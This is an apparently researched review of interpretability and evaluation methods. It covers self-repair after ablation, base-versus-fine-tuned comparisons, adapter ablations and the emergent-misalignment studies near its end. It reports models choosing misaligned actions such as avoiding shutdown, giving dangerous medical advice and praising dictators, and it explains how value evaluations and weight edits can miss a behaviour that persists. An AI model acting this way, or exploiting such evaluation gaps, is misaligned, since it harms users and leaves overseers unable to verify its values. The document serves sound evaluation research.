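A negative gain shows that a component contributes more as the core's signal fades, but not that it was opposing the answer to begin with. The lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted to three neurons in Mistral, averaged over true and false statements, show the difference.

| Neuron | Support with core intact (+1) | Core signal absent (0) | Core signal reversed (−1) |
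|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, no. 8773 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| Layer 24, no. 4907 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Layer 24, no. 5072 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Neuron 8773 fits the theory well. It opposes the correct verdict in the intact model, and removing the core's signal halves that opposition but doesn't make the neuron support the correct verdict. Neuron 5072 is a relay, so it weakens along with the core. But neuron 4907 contributes almost nothing in the intact model and starts to help as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues classify it as a counterweight because its gain is negative, but by the definitions used here it looks like a dormant backup that responds gradually.

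The same ambiguity affects Ahmad and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. They intervened on two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. All ten estimated gains were negative, seven of them reliably so, and they take this as evidence that the reported backups were counterweights. But four of the seven are among the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues identified. Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group already helped a little in the intact model and helped about three times as much after the name movers were removed. A group that behaves this way would have a negative gain even if it never opposed the right name.

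Earlier work on this circuit had found both mechanisms. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the heads that lower the logit of the right name. The main one lowers a word's logit when earlier parts of the model predict that word and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which helps the model predict "war". On the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", a name already in the sentence, so the head suppresses it a little. Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, so the head suppresses "Mary" less. This head and another like it accounted for 39% of the self-repair after McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers.

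When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads add more to the right answer, whereas the suppressing heads only subtract less from it. McDougall and colleagues found that when the name movers copy a name, their output makes the backup heads attend less to that name. Without that output, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. The name movers therefore inhibit the backup heads even in the intact model, which supports Ahmad and colleagues' claim that the connection exists before any ablation.

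Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model might contain backup heads because several layers may each be able to do the same job, and the earliest one to do it may also signal that the job is done. In support, they report that backup heads copy names in other kinds of text, and that these heads began to copy names on the name task when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The explanation can't cover everything, since they also report that some common types of head don't seem to undergo repair at all.

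Researchers haven't settled how much each mechanism contributes. Ahmad and colleagues measured a gain of −0.886 for the main suppressing head, about two and a half times the other six reliable gains combined. That suggests a larger role for suppression than the 39% that McDougall and colleagues found. The studies intervened on different sets of heads and measured different effects, so the numbers needn't match.

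On the evidence so far, "standing opposition" describes the suppressing heads and many late neurons well. It replaces the idea of a sudden switch, but not the idea of backups. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' contribution grew gradually as the researchers removed more of the name movers. When they held normalisation fixed, about 80% of the growth in the backups' importance remained, so rescaling can't explain most of it. An evaluator mainly needs to know whether the surviving behaviour has another source, and a negative gain doesn't show that.

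### Would a value be repaired too?

These experiments cover name completion, factual recall, true-or-false verdicts and predicting the next word of ordinary text. None of them measures a value. The verdict task comes closest to honesty, but it tests whether a model can distinguish true statements from false ones, not whether it tells the truth when it has a reason to lie.

These results apply only if later parts of the model can respond to what the evaluator removes. If the removal is in the last layer, little except normalisation can compensate. Projecting a direction out at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did with refusal, also blocks the simplest form of repair, because no later component can write along that direction again and any repair would have to use a different one. The single-layer ablations in these studies are therefore least informative about that kind of test.

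To mislead a test of a model's values, the compensation must also last through a full answer. Each study scored a single next token, whereas honesty or flattery may depend on hundreds of tokens, each of which affects the next. Small losses that the model doesn't compensate for could accumulate over a long answer, or the first few words could determine the rest.

Compensation may also depend on when the model acquired the value. Ahmad and colleagues found the same responses in the base versions of their models, so pretraining had already produced them. A short round of fine-tuning that adds a value may not create a backup or a counterweight for it. But compensation would be more likely if the fine-tuning mostly strengthens something that pretraining had already spread across many components.

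Finally, an evaluator's scoring method can hide more of a component's effect than the repair does. Suppose a model favours an honest answer over a dishonest one by a margin of 3 logits, and a component supplies 2 of them directly. If later components make up 70% of those 2 logits when the component is removed, the margin falls to 2.4, and the probability that the model chooses the honest answer of the two falls from about 95% to 92%. Without repair, the margin would be 1 and the probability 73%. But if the evaluator records only which answer the model prefers, the score is the same in all three cases.

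## What does a fine-tuned model's difference from its starting model leave out?

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model leaves out whatever the starting model already did, and for refusal this can be about half of the behaviour. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat model built from each. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%.

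The base models' rate was already 48%, so chat training accounts for only 42 points of the chat models' 90% rate.

### How firm is the base figure?

The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". This method probably missed some refusals, especially from base models, which write less predictably.

A bigger worry is that the base models of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, which came out after ChatGPT, may have learned to refuse from chatbot-written refusals in their pretraining text. Some developers also add such material deliberately. The report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining on text generated by earlier Qwen models and on instruction data. Such a model is still a base model in that it has only had pretraining, but its pretraining included some data usually used in later training.

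LLaMA 1 7B is the useful exception, because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, whereas its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. When the researchers steered LLaMA 1 towards refusal, it often said that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it. Counting refusals by stock phrases includes "I don't know how to", which is poor evidence of a value.

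The base figure also depends heavily on the prompt, because a base model continues whatever text it receives. Pythia-12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers as a user and an assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals also claimed to be unable to help. A chat model that refused 90% would have an increment of 77 points against the first figure and −10 points against the second.

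### Does the refusal direction predate chat training?

The 2024 researchers also looked for the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found in chat models. They computed one direction from each base model and another from its chat version. Adding either direction to the base model's activations made it refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Projecting the direction out of the Qwen and Gemma base models almost eliminated their refusals. The researchers concluded that chat training had mostly strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

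LLaMA 1 was again an exception. Projecting out the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Projecting out the chat model Vicuna's own direction did stop it from refusing, but projecting out the base model's direction did not.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, a 2025 follow-up by Du, Li and colleagues, suggests that LLaMA 1 is less unusual than it looked. They extracted refusal directions from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, its Instruct version, and a version that other developers had trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. They then tried each direction on the Instruct model.

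| Direction used on the Instruct model | Harmful requests refused after projecting it out | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| The SFT version's | 36% | 98% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction has little effect in the Instruct model, and it points a very different way from the Instruct model's own. Du and colleagues report the same pattern for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Directions transfer from chat models to base models, as the 2024 researchers had found, but they transfer poorly from base models to chat models.

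The Instruct model may still have inherited something from its base model. The Llama base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, and projecting out its own refusal direction lowered that only to 17%. The direction had little effect on refusal even in the model it came from, so its failure in the Instruct model is weak evidence about what chat training kept. Also, more than one direction may control refusal.

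The results were different for judgements of truth. Du and colleagues also extracted a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and used it to flip models' verdicts. The base model's direction worked about as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own, with differences of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip. This direction tracks whether a statement is true, which is different from a willingness to tell the truth. Still, pretraining seems to supply more of some behaviours than of others, so an evaluator can't assume that comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model leaves out the same share of every behaviour.

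### The ceiling effect

Even if training pushes two models equally hard, the one that starts higher will show a smaller difference. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and complying, and favours refusal by a margin of $m$ logits. The probability that it refuses is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Now suppose that training adds 2 to the margin in each of two models.

| | Margin before | Score before | Margin after | Score after |
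|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1.0 | 27% | 1.0 | 73% |
| Model B | 2.9 | 95% | 4.9 | 99% |

Model A gains 46 points and model B gains 4. Model B started only 5 points below the highest possible score, a distance called its headroom, so no training could have raised its score by more than 5 points. An evaluator who compared the two training runs by points gained would conclude that the first worked about ten times as well.

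The logit scale removes this distortion. A rise in refusal rate from 48% to 90% is a shift of about 2.3 logits. If the base models had started at 90%, the same shift would have taken them to about 99%, a gain of 9 points instead of 42. Comparing failure rates also helps. Model B's failure rate falls from 5% to 0.7%, a sevenfold improvement.

The conversion can mislead because a percentage averages over prompts with different margins. A model with a margin of +6 on 95 prompts and −6 on the other 5 also scores about 95%, but adding 2 to every margin raises its score by less than half a point, because the margins on those 5 prompts are still well below zero. High scores are also hard to measure precisely. On 100 prompts, a rise from 95% to 99% means four fewer failures, which could easily be luck.

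A gain in logits is also still an increment, so it doesn't show which of the two models refuses more often.

### A real gain from old machinery

Even when training produces a large gain, it may rely on machinery the model already had. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested this by auditing nine training recipes. They studied whether a model follows evidence in its prompt when that evidence contradicts what it has memorised. For example, a model might read that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then have to say where it is. Following the prompt isn't a moral value, and a good model should sometimes ignore it. The case is still relevant because developers train for this tendency and the audit looks inside the models before and after training.

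All nine recipes started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Gupta and Gupta call it the base model, but it had already had instruction training, so anything "pre-existing" was present in that model but may not have been there after pretraining alone. Three recipes used SFT, and one used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The other five used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and favours those with the highest rewards.

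The main test used 1,089 questions that the starting model could answer from memory. Of the starting model's answers that matched either the prompt or the memorised fact, 56% matched the prompt. DPO raised this to 65%, and SFT on examples of conflicting evidence raised it to 62%. None of the GRPO recipes raised it above 60%. On a second test, made of questions like those in the DPO training data, the same DPO training raised the rate from 59% to 96%.

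Gupta and Gupta switched off each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn to see which mattered, then did the same in models from six of the nine recipes. In each of these models, at least seven of the eight most important heads were also among the starting model's top eight. None of these top heads were among the most important for a factual recall task. Removing the starting model's top eight together did about 19 times as much damage on the conflict task as on recall. But switching off one head at a time can miss backup heads, which matter only when another head is gone.

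Gupta and Gupta also estimated a direction from the starting model by taking its average activations when it followed the prompt and subtracting its average activations when it followed its memory. They then added or subtracted this direction, using random directions of the same size as a control.

| Intervention | Followed the prompt | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the starting model | 57% | 46% |
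| Subtracted from the DPO model | 43% | 70% |
| Subtracted from the conflict-SFT model | 27% | 67% |

Without any intervention, the starting model followed the prompt on 47% of these questions and the DPO model on 76%. Adding the direction to the starting model raised its rate to 57%, which is 35% of the DPO gain. Adding the direction more strongly recovered 40% of the gain, but it changed the model's other predictions more than the researchers' limit allowed.

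Subtracting the direction suppresses the gains from training, as Gupta and Gupta report, but doesn't isolate them. It left the trained models at 43% and 27%, below the untouched starting model, though the comparison is rough because each model had a slightly different set of questions. Subtraction therefore seems to remove some of what the starting model already did, along with what training added. It also made the DPO model more likely to give neither answer. Adding the direction tests the gain more directly, and it leaves 65% of the gain unexplained. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that a stable direction and a stable set of heads can't rule out new computation elsewhere.

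The DPO model follows its prompt more often than the starting model does, but much of this gain depends on components that the starting model already had and used less. An evaluator could therefore find no new heads even though training changed the model's behavior, and a large gain doesn't mean the starting model lacked the ability. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they come from matching words in the answers, a method that agreed only moderately with a language model acting as judge.

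### When the training data carries little signal

A small difference can mean that the training didn't target the value, rather than that the starting model already had it. One of Gupta and Gupta's GRPO recipes raised a question-answering score from 0.44 to 0.56 but barely changed how often the model followed its prompt, a behaviour the recipe's reward had not targeted.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found something similar for opinions. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during training. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They call a change in these stances a value drift.

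Supervised fine-tuning caused large shifts in the models' stances early in training. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 points and got close to its peak within the first tenth of training. The researchers then trained the models on two popular sets of human or AI preferences. Most stances moved much less, but one method increased the share of supportive answers about climate change by 27 points.

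Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preference data contained little information about values. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed in style or length. To test this, they generated supportive and opposing answers to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO increased support on immigration by 53 points when they marked the supportive answers as preferred, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when they marked the opposing answers as preferred. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, shifted support by no more than 2 points either way.

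A small difference can mean that the starting model already had the value, that the training data carried no signal about it, or that the training method kept the model close to its starting point. Only the first implies a high level of the value, and an evaluator can check it with the starting model's score alone. To tell the other two apart, the evaluator has to see whether the preferred and rejected answers differ on the value.

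Opposite changes during training can also cancel. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* scores Olmo-3-7B on 265 values after each training stage. The model became safer during SFT and less safe during DPO, and reinforcement learning changed little. Comparing only the first and last versions would hide much of this. Many of the safety-related values also rose and fell with the model's general tendency to refuse, so they don't amount to many independent changes.

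A preference that existed before the last stage of training may even be more stable than one the last stage created. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. Some versions were neutral after the first stage and leaned Republican only after the second. Others leaned Republican after both. The researchers then tried to flip the models' answers with five interventions, three applied while the model was running and two that changed its weights. The interventions flipped between 2% and 36% of answers in the models that leaned Republican only after the second stage, and between 0% and 20% in those that leaned Republican after both. Every intervention had a lower rate in the second group. The groups are broad, so the second may simply have ended training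 with stronger preferences. But an evaluator who measured only what the last stage changed would have no reason to expect the second group's answers to be harder to flip.

### Do differences from pretraining survive?

What the comparison leaves out matters most if it survives fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's. All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO.

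The test had thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the scenarios that the synthetic documents covered, so lower is better.

| Pretraining data | Before SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 34.9% | −9.8 |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | −0.1 |
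| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% | −23.9 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% | +4.0 |

The model that saw documents about well-behaved AI is the best of the four by a wide margin, but it looks like the worst from the last column alone because it is the only one that clearly deteriorated. The prompts before and after training weren't identical, which could affect the size of the changes, but the order is the same when the later prompt also tells the model that it is an AI assistant.

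The benefit of the good documents survived. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The good documents also helped in scenarios with no matching documents, reducing misaligned choices from 40% to 6% before any further training.

The harm from the bad documents did not persist in the same way. That model started out worse than the one trained on ordinary text and ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added the bad documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted, with 45% to 46% of choices misaligned after SFT and DPO. They trained one model per condition. Their safety training dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content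 rather than the risks in the test, so training aimed at those risks might have narrowed the gaps more.

Other work finds that some pretrained tendencies last and others don't. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviours learned in fine-tuning, but behaviours learned in pretraining survive it far better. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the researchers continued training their models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every model's scores on tests of values fell, but models that had learned their values from the start of pretraining still scored higher than the others. Early training gave no clear protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks' success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

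### Tools that list differences

Researchers can also compare the insides of two models, which they call model diffing. One tool for this is the crosscoder. It learns a dictionary of features, which are directions that tend to stand for recognisable concepts, and uses the same dictionary to reconstruct the activations of both models. Each feature gets one vector for the starting model and another for the fine-tuned model. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, compare the lengths of the two vectors:

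$$R = \frac{\lVert d_{\text{start}} \rVert}{\lVert d_{\text{start}} \rVert + \lVert d_{\text{tuned}} \rVert}$$

If the vectors are equally long, $R$ is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. A value near 0 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model, and a value near 1 means it belongs to the starting model.

A search for differences lists the features whose $R$ is furthest from 0.5. If a single feature makes both models honest with equal strength, its $R$ is 0.5, so it isn't listed, even though removing it might destroy the behaviour. An evaluator who reads only the list won't see this feature, although it is in the dictionary. Some diffing methods also look for shared features that the fine-tuned model uses more, which could catch a case like the one Gupta and Gupta studied, but they would still miss a feature that both models use equally.

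Standard crosscoders can also miss a small change from narrow fine-tuning, because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately and so use most of their capacity on common, shared features. Kassem and colleagues address this by reserving 80% of the dictionary for features that aren't shared and training those features to predict the difference between the two models. This makes the crosscoder better at finding what fine-tuning changed, but no better at showing what the starting model already did.

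The list can also include features that aren't new. Barez and colleagues explain that a common training penalty, which keeps most features inactive at any one time, can make a crosscoder label a shared feature as exclusive to one model. Fine-tuning can also change a feature's direction, and current tools can't distinguish the result from a new feature. For example, the direction for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B changed so much that a tool might list refusal as new, although the base model already refused 21% of harmful requests.

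How far a model's weights moved is not a reliable measure of how much its behaviour changed. In Gupta and Gupta's audit, the weights moved further in SFT control models, whose training contained no conflicting evidence, than in the DPO models whose behaviour had changed most.

To avoid counting a feature as new when it isn't, Kassem and colleagues also add each candidate feature to the starting model and check whether it can already produce the behaviour there. But they check only the three highest-ranked features that the two models don't share, so they would not test a feature that supports the behaviour equally in both.

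## What does switching off an adapter, or part of one, show?

Switching off a whole adapter brings back the starting model, so the test shows only what training added to that model's score. In the honesty example, training added one point. One likely reason it added so little is that the adapter had little to learn.

### Why an adapter may learn little

Fine-tuning on example answers raises the probability of each next token in the example. If the model gives the right token a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$. The loss changes with that token's logit $z$ at the rate

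$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

The adapter's weights change only in response to this error and the matching errors on the wrong tokens. If the frozen model already gives the right token a probability of 0.95, the error is 0.05. If it gives the token a probability of 0.05, the error is 0.95, 19 times as large.

A small training error can still change the adapter's weights a lot, because common training algorithms rescale their updates. But the change may have little to do with honesty. If the frozen model already answers honestly, the training examples may differ from its own answers mainly in length or tone, and the adapter may mostly learn those differences.

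Experiments on inoculation prompting support this account. In this technique, researchers add an instruction asking for an unwanted behaviour to each training example, then test the model without the instruction. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capitals. When each example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, though still often in capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, which reduced the pressure to change how the model behaves in general.

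Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, measured before training how strongly each candidate instruction produced the unwanted behaviour. The instructions that produced it most strongly also tended to be the best at stopping the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no correlation could be calculated because none of the instructions produced the behaviour before training.

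In these experiments the prompt supplied the behaviour, whereas in the honesty example the frozen weights would. A low score without a prompt also doesn't prove that the adapter learned nothing. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code with such an instruction could still behave badly across many topics when a test prompt included "You write insecure code".

### The frozen model underneath

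The adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, whatever it learns. For a given input $x$, the frozen weights contribute the same term, $W_0x$, whether the adapter is on or off. The adapter can still change the model's behaviour completely, because it adds its own term, which changes what later layers receive. But a model that refused harmful requests before training still has the weights that produced those refusals, even if an adapter now makes it comply.

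The same applies to unwanted traits. If an adapter is trained to stop a model from flattering its users, the original weights that produced the flattery are still there, and switching off the adapter brings the flattery back. A good score with the adapter on is no evidence that training erased the trait.

Comparing a model's behaviour with the adapter on and off also requires a control, because training on almost anything can shift behaviour. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on neutral data, designed to encourage no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted traits about half as much as training on a different trait typically did, and far less than training on the trait itself. An evaluator who finds a shift of a few points should compare it with the shift from an adapter trained on neutral data before attributing it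 to the honesty data.

### Splitting an adapter in two

Evaluators can also switch off part of an adapter. Gröger and colleagues did this in 18 models, splitting what each adapter adds into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. If $z(x)$ is what an adapted matrix receives on input $x$, and $\mu$ is its average over held-out prompts, the adapter adds

$$BA\,z(x) = \underbrace{BA\,\mu}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{BA\,(z(x)-\mu)}_{\text{input-specific}}$$

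They trained adapters on four "traits": answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic, or in bullet points. These are styles rather than values. The frozen model wrote the training answers under a system prompt asking for the style, so it could already produce each behaviour when asked. The adapter then learned to produce the same answers without that prompt.

The adapters kept 88% of their gain on traits with only the shared part switched on, and 33% with only the input-specific part on. The shared part therefore accounts for 88% of the gain if we test it alone, but only 67% (100 − 33) if we measure the loss from removing it.

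Both figures are correct, and they differ because the two parts overlap. Of every 100 points of gain, 67 disappear without the shared part and 12 disappear without the input-specific part. Either part can supply the remaining 21, which is the interaction from the earlier two-component examples (88 + 33 − 100 = 21). This is a net figure, because any gain that needs both parts would reduce it.

The same subtraction works for the other things the researchers trained. "Transformations" are simple operations such as repeating the input. "Arbitrary rules" are a letter cipher and a lookup table that the frozen model could not have learned before. The 17 tasks are tests of knowledge and reasoning.

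| What the adapter learned | Gain kept with shared part only | Gain kept without shared part | Overlap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | 88% | 33% | 21 |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% | 49 |
| Arbitrary rules | 74% | 26% | 0 |
| Tasks | 85% | 61% | 46 |

The overlap disappears for the arbitrary rules, the one group where the adapter had to supply something new. A plausible explanation is that, for the other groups, both parts of the adapter can trigger abilities that the frozen model already has. Gröger and colleagues also trained a much simpler adapter that adds one constant vector per layer. Its average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for ordinary LoRA and 0.620 for the starting models. The added vectors are the same for every question, so the differences between answers must come from the frozen model.

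But the zero in the table should be read with caution, because it averages an overlap of 17 points for the cipher and −17 points for the lookup table, where the two parts seem to need each other. Both estimates are also very uncertain.

### The choice of test changes the answer

The measured contribution of a part also depends on how the experimenter removes it. The adapters kept 61% of their gain on tasks when the shared part was estimated at the last token of the prompt and subtracted at every position. When Gröger and colleagues estimated one average for the last token and another for the earlier tokens, and subtracted each at its own positions, the adapters kept 84%. When they projected out the direction of the shared part, the adapters kept 75%. The loss attributed to the shared part therefore ranged from 16% to 39% for the same adapters.

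The result also depends on how answers are scored. For most traits, the score measured how closely an answer's wording matched the training answer's. When the researchers instead counted whether answers were in French, the typical adapter kept 99% of its gain with only the shared part and 16% without it. By this measure, the shared part accounts for 99% or 84% of the gain, depending on whether it is kept alone or removed, rather than 88% or 67%.

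Removing one part of an adapter at a time can understate the adapter's effect by more than half. On the 17 tasks, Mistral-7B's adapters kept 75% of their gain with only the shared part and 78% without it. An evaluator would therefore measure a 22% loss from removing the shared part and a 25% loss from removing the rest, leaving 53% of the gain unexplained. Gröger and colleagues describe this as two routes to the same gain.

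On traits and transformations, however, the same model kept only 47% with the shared part and 18% without it, well short of 100% combined. The two parts may depend on each other there, or the model may break when its adapter is incomplete. In a related experiment, the shared part alone sometimes made Mistral-7B repeat one token in over 90% of its answers. If removing a part breaks the model, the behaviour disappears along with everything else, so the part can look more important to that behaviour than it is.

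Experimenters can also turn an adapter off for part of the time. Across six tests of generated text, adapters that were on only while the model processed the prompt kept 83% of their gain, and adapters that were on only while it generated the output kept 12%. But on DBpedia, a test of sorting articles by topic, they kept 82% and 99% respectively. Turning the adapter off during the prompt therefore removed about 1% of the gain, and turning it off during the output removed 18%, although the adapter had produced the whole gain.

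The reasoning adapter that Ward and colleagues ablated showed the opposite of redundancy on AIME, a 30-problem mathematics exam. Removing its MLP pieces lowered the score from 0.500 to 0.133. That is four correct answers, three fewer than the starting model got without the adapter, though luck may explain part of that difference. Removing the attention pieces instead lowered the score to 0.367, which kept about half of the adapter's gain over the starting model. The two losses add up to far more than the whole gain, which suggests that the pieces depend on each other. On MATH500, the two sets of pieces contributed 87% and 13% of the gain and neither overlapped nor depended on each other.

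### An adapter that gives bad medical advice

The styles in these experiments are harmless. A 2026 experiment studied an adapter trained to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct give bad medical advice. It was one author's exploratory work with a single random seed, so its numbers are best treated as an illustration.

The researcher divided the model into 1,008 units, each an attention head or a block of MLP neurons. The researcher then ran the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same question and, in chosen units, replaced the fine-tuned model's activity with the starting model's. A search for the units that did most to restore safe answers selected 17 attention heads. An AI judge then rated the answers to 36 new questions without knowing which condition had produced each answer.

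| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads pasted from starting model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples added to the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Pasting the 17 heads cut the unsafe answers from 29 to 1, the same number as in the starting model. The direction in the last row is the fine-tuned model's average activity on medical prompts minus the starting model's. Removing it also had a large effect, but left half of the answers unsafe.

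The result shows that pasting into these 17 heads can restore safe behaviour. The bad advice did not necessarily come from them, because pasting not only switches a component off but also brings in the starting model's response to the question. The result is consistent with the researcher's explanation that the frozen model's safe behaviour had been overridden rather than erased.

The units whose weights the adapter changed most were also not the ones that affected behaviour. The rank correlation between weight change and effect on behaviour was −0.167, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The search tested only the 200 units with the largest weight changes, which may have weakened the correlation. Still, an evaluator who ablated the units with the largest weight changes would probably have missed the heads that mattered here.

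The researcher then added the direction to the starting model to see whether it would produce bad advice. On multiple-choice questions, the margin for the safe answer fell from +25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size left it at +19.9. By that measure, the model no longer preferred safe advice. But when it wrote its own answers to 15 questions, 9 were still safe, compared with 14 without the direction. With the random direction, 12 were safe, so some of the drop was probably general disruption. Only two answers were clearly unsafe with the real direction, and one with the random direction.

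### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on bad advice in one area can also change its behaviour in others, which is called emergent misalignment. In the original example, from 2025, researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, argues that such training draws on something already in the starting model. A persona here is a character the model can write as, and a subspace is a small set of directions taken together. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same text twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its activations differed. The directions extracted from these differences in four unrelated subject areas overlapped about 657 times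 as much as random ones would. Nadaf extracted them before any training on bad advice, but the model had already been instruction-tuned, so they may not date from pretraining.

Adding these directions to the untouched model made it give misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. The effect of removing them depended on where and when Nadaf removed them.

| What Nadaf removed the subspace from | Result |
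|---|---|
| Activations, throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0% |
| Weight updates, throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned, against 26.7% without the removal |
| Activations, after fine-tuning | About 36% of the misalignment disappeared |
| The finished adapter's weights | No reduction in misalignment |

The subspace made up only 0.3% of the finished adapter's weight change, so subtracting it left almost all of the adapter in place. The adapter can also write along other directions that cause later, frozen layers to produce the persona activity. Subtracting the subspace from the weights doesn't prevent this, whereas projecting the persona directions out of the activations removes that activity whatever its source.

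Even projecting the subspace out of the activations after training removed only about a third of the misalignment. Other mechanisms may produce the rest, or the projection may be a weak intervention at that stage. Nadaf says the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Nadaf also edited the model's weights to stop them writing along the persona directions, then added the directions back to the activations in increasing doses. The misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. Someone who checked only that the edit had been applied correctly could have wrongly concluded that the directions were gone.

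These results come from only one model, and the projection that prevented misalignment during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. The projection may have made the model unable to play any reckless character. Nadaf also scored the edits to finished weights by the probability the model assigned to prepared answers, without judging any answers it wrote. The medical-advice experiment shows how far those two kinds of score can differ.

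Adapters may use the persona directions more than other kinds of fine-tuning do. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that when they trained a LoRA adapter on insecure code, its changes lay along such a direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance. Training all the weights spread the changes out. This is compatible with Nadaf's 0.3%, because several times chance can still be a small share of an update.

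### What training on bad advice suppresses

Fine-tuning can also cause misalignment by weakening features that suppress it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after training on bad advice, and tested the 1,000 whose activity had fallen most. The feature with the largest fall was normally active at the start of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and the answers stayed coherent.

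Many of the features that best restored good behaviour had little effect when the researchers suppressed them in the original model. An evaluator who ran only that ablation might have dismissed them as irrelevant to alignment. OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while others drive it. Redundancy could also explain the result, because the original model may have enough other support for good behaviour that suppressing any one feature changes little. OpenAI didn't test whether suppressing several of them together would have a larger effect.

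### Directions that don't transfer

Removing a direction linked to misalignment in one model can make another model more misaligned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, after which 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Projecting out the direction they extracted from this model cut the rate to 1.30%, but projecting out a direction from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

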